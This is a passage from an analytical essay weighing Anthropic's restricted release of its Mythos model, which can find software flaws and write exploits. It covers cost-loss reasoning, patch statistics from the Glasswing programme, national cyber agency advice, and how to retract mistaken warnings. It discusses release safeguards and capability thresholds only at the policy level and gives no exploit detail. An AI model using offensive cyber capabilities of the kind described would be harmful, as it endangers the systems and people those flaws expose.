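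The most interesting objection was that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more widely that spring and no catastrophe followed. Outside testing suggested that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. If the two models were equally dangerous, the lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI's release suggests that releasing Mythos widely would not have caused one either.

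In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin answered a critic who had made this kind of argument. Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had made an alarming video about the model. He was "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated, but thought the absence of visible disasters was weak evidence that they had been, because safeguards might be working, most break-ins might still be undiscovered, or criminals might be slow to change.

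Two months without a disaster after a model's release is weak evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a publicly visible disaster within two months of release, and a harmless one had none. If the model was initially 50% likely to be dangerous, two quiet months would lower that probability only to 47%. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that agencies reported in the autumn came months after models had the necessary skills.

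The objection is stronger against the way Anthropic restricted Mythos. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release is evidence about a model with safeguards. Wiblin agreed that wide access to Mythos with very strict safeguards would probably have been fine, but Anthropic's position was that it didn't yet have good enough safeguards.

Wiblin also replied that if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, people should worry more, because the ability was spreading faster. Faster spread is a good reason for defenders to hurry, but it weakens the case for restricting one model. A RUSI guest commentary argued that capabilities like those of Mythos were likely to spread and that holding back a single model could not contain them. On that view, Anthropic could only delay the spread, and what mattered was who could use the extra time. IAPS noted that the programme appeared to leave out major makers of industrial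 control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants.

The cost-loss rule gives a rough answer. Suppose the restriction cost Anthropic and its would-be customers $200 million, and would have halved a loss of $10 billion, which is about what the NotPetya malware caused. The restriction was then worthwhile if the chance of such a loss was above 4%. In April, with new safeguards unfinished, a reasonable person could have put the chance above or below 4%. So the decision was defensible even if the most alarming descriptions of the model were wrong.

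The restriction lasted nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic had announced in April that it would put safeguards in place before a release, so the quick release was not necessarily an admission that the danger had been exaggerated, though critics could take it as one. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers, according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

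### What the programme has fixed

The point of buying time was to repair software before attackers could find the same flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, has a copy of the dashboard's figures from May.

| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
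| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports came in. (Many will never get a patch, because maintainers judge them too minor.)

The best-known assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was harsher. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

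Those two figures add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total, so the two sides agree on how many flaws Anthropic reported but not on how many maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck used the dashboard's ledger, a list of individual findings that lags behind the headline count. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck in September, noticed the same mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, with 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 in the headline. By November the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the headline 208. VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic had recorded "just 15 additional fixes" since September is therefore a poor measure of how fast maintainers were working. It is fair, though, to criticize Anthropic for not keeping its two counts consistent.

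The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's reading, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco fix in their own software. In April alone, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, more than the 217 in the whole ledger.

Other parts of VulnCheck's criticism hold up better:

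- Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.
- In September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings that had both ratings as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. This weakens Anthropic's early claim of thousands of severe flaws.
- Of 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. At the usual rate of about 1.4% there would have been six. Either the flaws were less useful than most or defenders fixed them in time, and the number alone can't tell us which.

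Anthropic attributes the slow progress to a shortage of people. By October its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Outside firms confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November were real flaws. Anthropic now sends many reports to maintainers without that check, which moves some of the work onto volunteers.

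The nine-week head start did little for open-source software. Six weeks after the launch, maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws. The head start was more useful to large partners that could repair their own products.

### Actions that pay under either reading

Some defences are worth their cost even if the claim is false. Suppose an action costs *C*, brings a benefit *B* whether or not the claim is true, and would avert a fraction *r* of a loss *L* if it is true. The action is worth taking when the probability that the claim is true exceeds (*C* − *B*)/(*rL*), and when *B* is larger than *C*, it is worth taking at any probability. For example, faster patching might cost $1 million a year and prevent $700,000 of ordinary break-ins. If it would also avert 40% of a $50 million loss from the claimed threat, the threshold drops from 5% to 1.5%, because only the other $300,000 of the cost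 depends on the AI claim.

The NCSC's advice in 2026 consisted mostly of such actions. In September, when officials had seen no rise in attacks, it told organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way", according to Martin. In November it reported many more attacks but no new weaknesses, and recommended established good practice. On 1 December it announced a step change and told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, patch the rest quickly, and use passkeys or a second login check. The NCSC acknowledged that this wasn't new advice. The list also closely resembles the Five Eyes' priorities from June, as summarised in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a blog post by the British IT company ramsac.

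A reader who couldn't decide between November's headline and December's therefore had the same work to do on Monday morning.

The speed did change. In December the NCSC asked for patches "within hours (rather than days)". Patching that fast is risky, because a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. One survey that IAPS cites found that only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment patched at least monthly, and nearly half of respondents gave downtime as a main obstacle.

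IAPS supports the case for acting quickly by citing a fall in the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The fall is probably real but exaggerated, because flaws disclosed in April 2026 could be included in the average only if they were exploited quickly. A sensible order is to disconnect what nobody needs, which is cheap, and then spend money on fixing flaws faster in whatever still faces the internet.

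The same approach works for other threats. A rule that staff must ring a known number before making a large payment would stop fraud by cloned voice as well as by ordinary forged email. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not chatbots prove useful to terrorists. By contrast, a product that only detects AI-written malware is worth buying only if the claims about that malware are true.

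### Setting triggers in advance

More expensive measures can wait for a trigger, an observation that people agree in advance will lead to a particular action. Without one, people can easily dismiss each new piece of evidence as not quite enough.

A trigger should be strong enough to carry the estimate past the threshold. Someone who puts a claim at 2% and would act above 10% needs evidence at least 5.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. In the earlier example, the press release had a multiplier of 1.5 and wouldn't do, while the independent test had a multiplier of ten and would. A medium-sized company might write down something like this:

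| If this happens | Do this | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that an open-weight model can take over a network like Zero Energy | Patch internet-facing systems within a day instead of a week | A yearly review finds that fast patches cause more damage than they prevent |
| Two national agencies report AI-run break-ins in the company's industry | Pay for round-the-clock monitoring | A year passes without such reports |

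Triggers need to come early enough to leave time for the action. "When one of our competitors is hit" is a clear trigger, but it comes too late for any action that takes a year.

GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and AISI ran its supporting tests from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, according to Constantin. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. The rating did not mean "too dangerous to release", so it's worth checking what a company has promised to do when a model crosses a threshold.

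A trigger can also fail to go off because the test was too weak. Developers can avoid this by applying safeguards unless they can rule out the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This produces more false alarms, which is acceptable where a miss would be disastrous.

### Withdrawing a warning

Some warnings will turn out to be wrong, and people will trust the next one more if somebody retracts the wrong one properly. Wiblin did this well. In April he had described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", and he later wrote that he wished he hadn't. He explained that he had wrongly assumed that a model which finds serious flaws in every major system can also combine them into a complete break-in, and that he hadn't allowed for how well defended iPhones are. He also said he still believed that AI had become a very big deal for computer security.

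It helps to say why the warning no longer applies. It may have been mistaken, the facts may have changed, or people may have acted on it. A mistaken warning should lower trust in the method behind it, but one that people acted on shouldn't, and the defences that made the threat harmless may need to stay in place.

Whoever issued the warning should also leave the old version visible. MIT Sloan's note about its ransomware paper did not mention the 80% figure. Anthropic's ledger is a better model. Each entry has a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. When Anthropic withdraws a finding, the fingerprint and date stay on the list with a label. Three of the dashboard's totals fell in November, and Anthropic explained in *About this dashboard* that many of the reported findings had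 been duplicates of its own.
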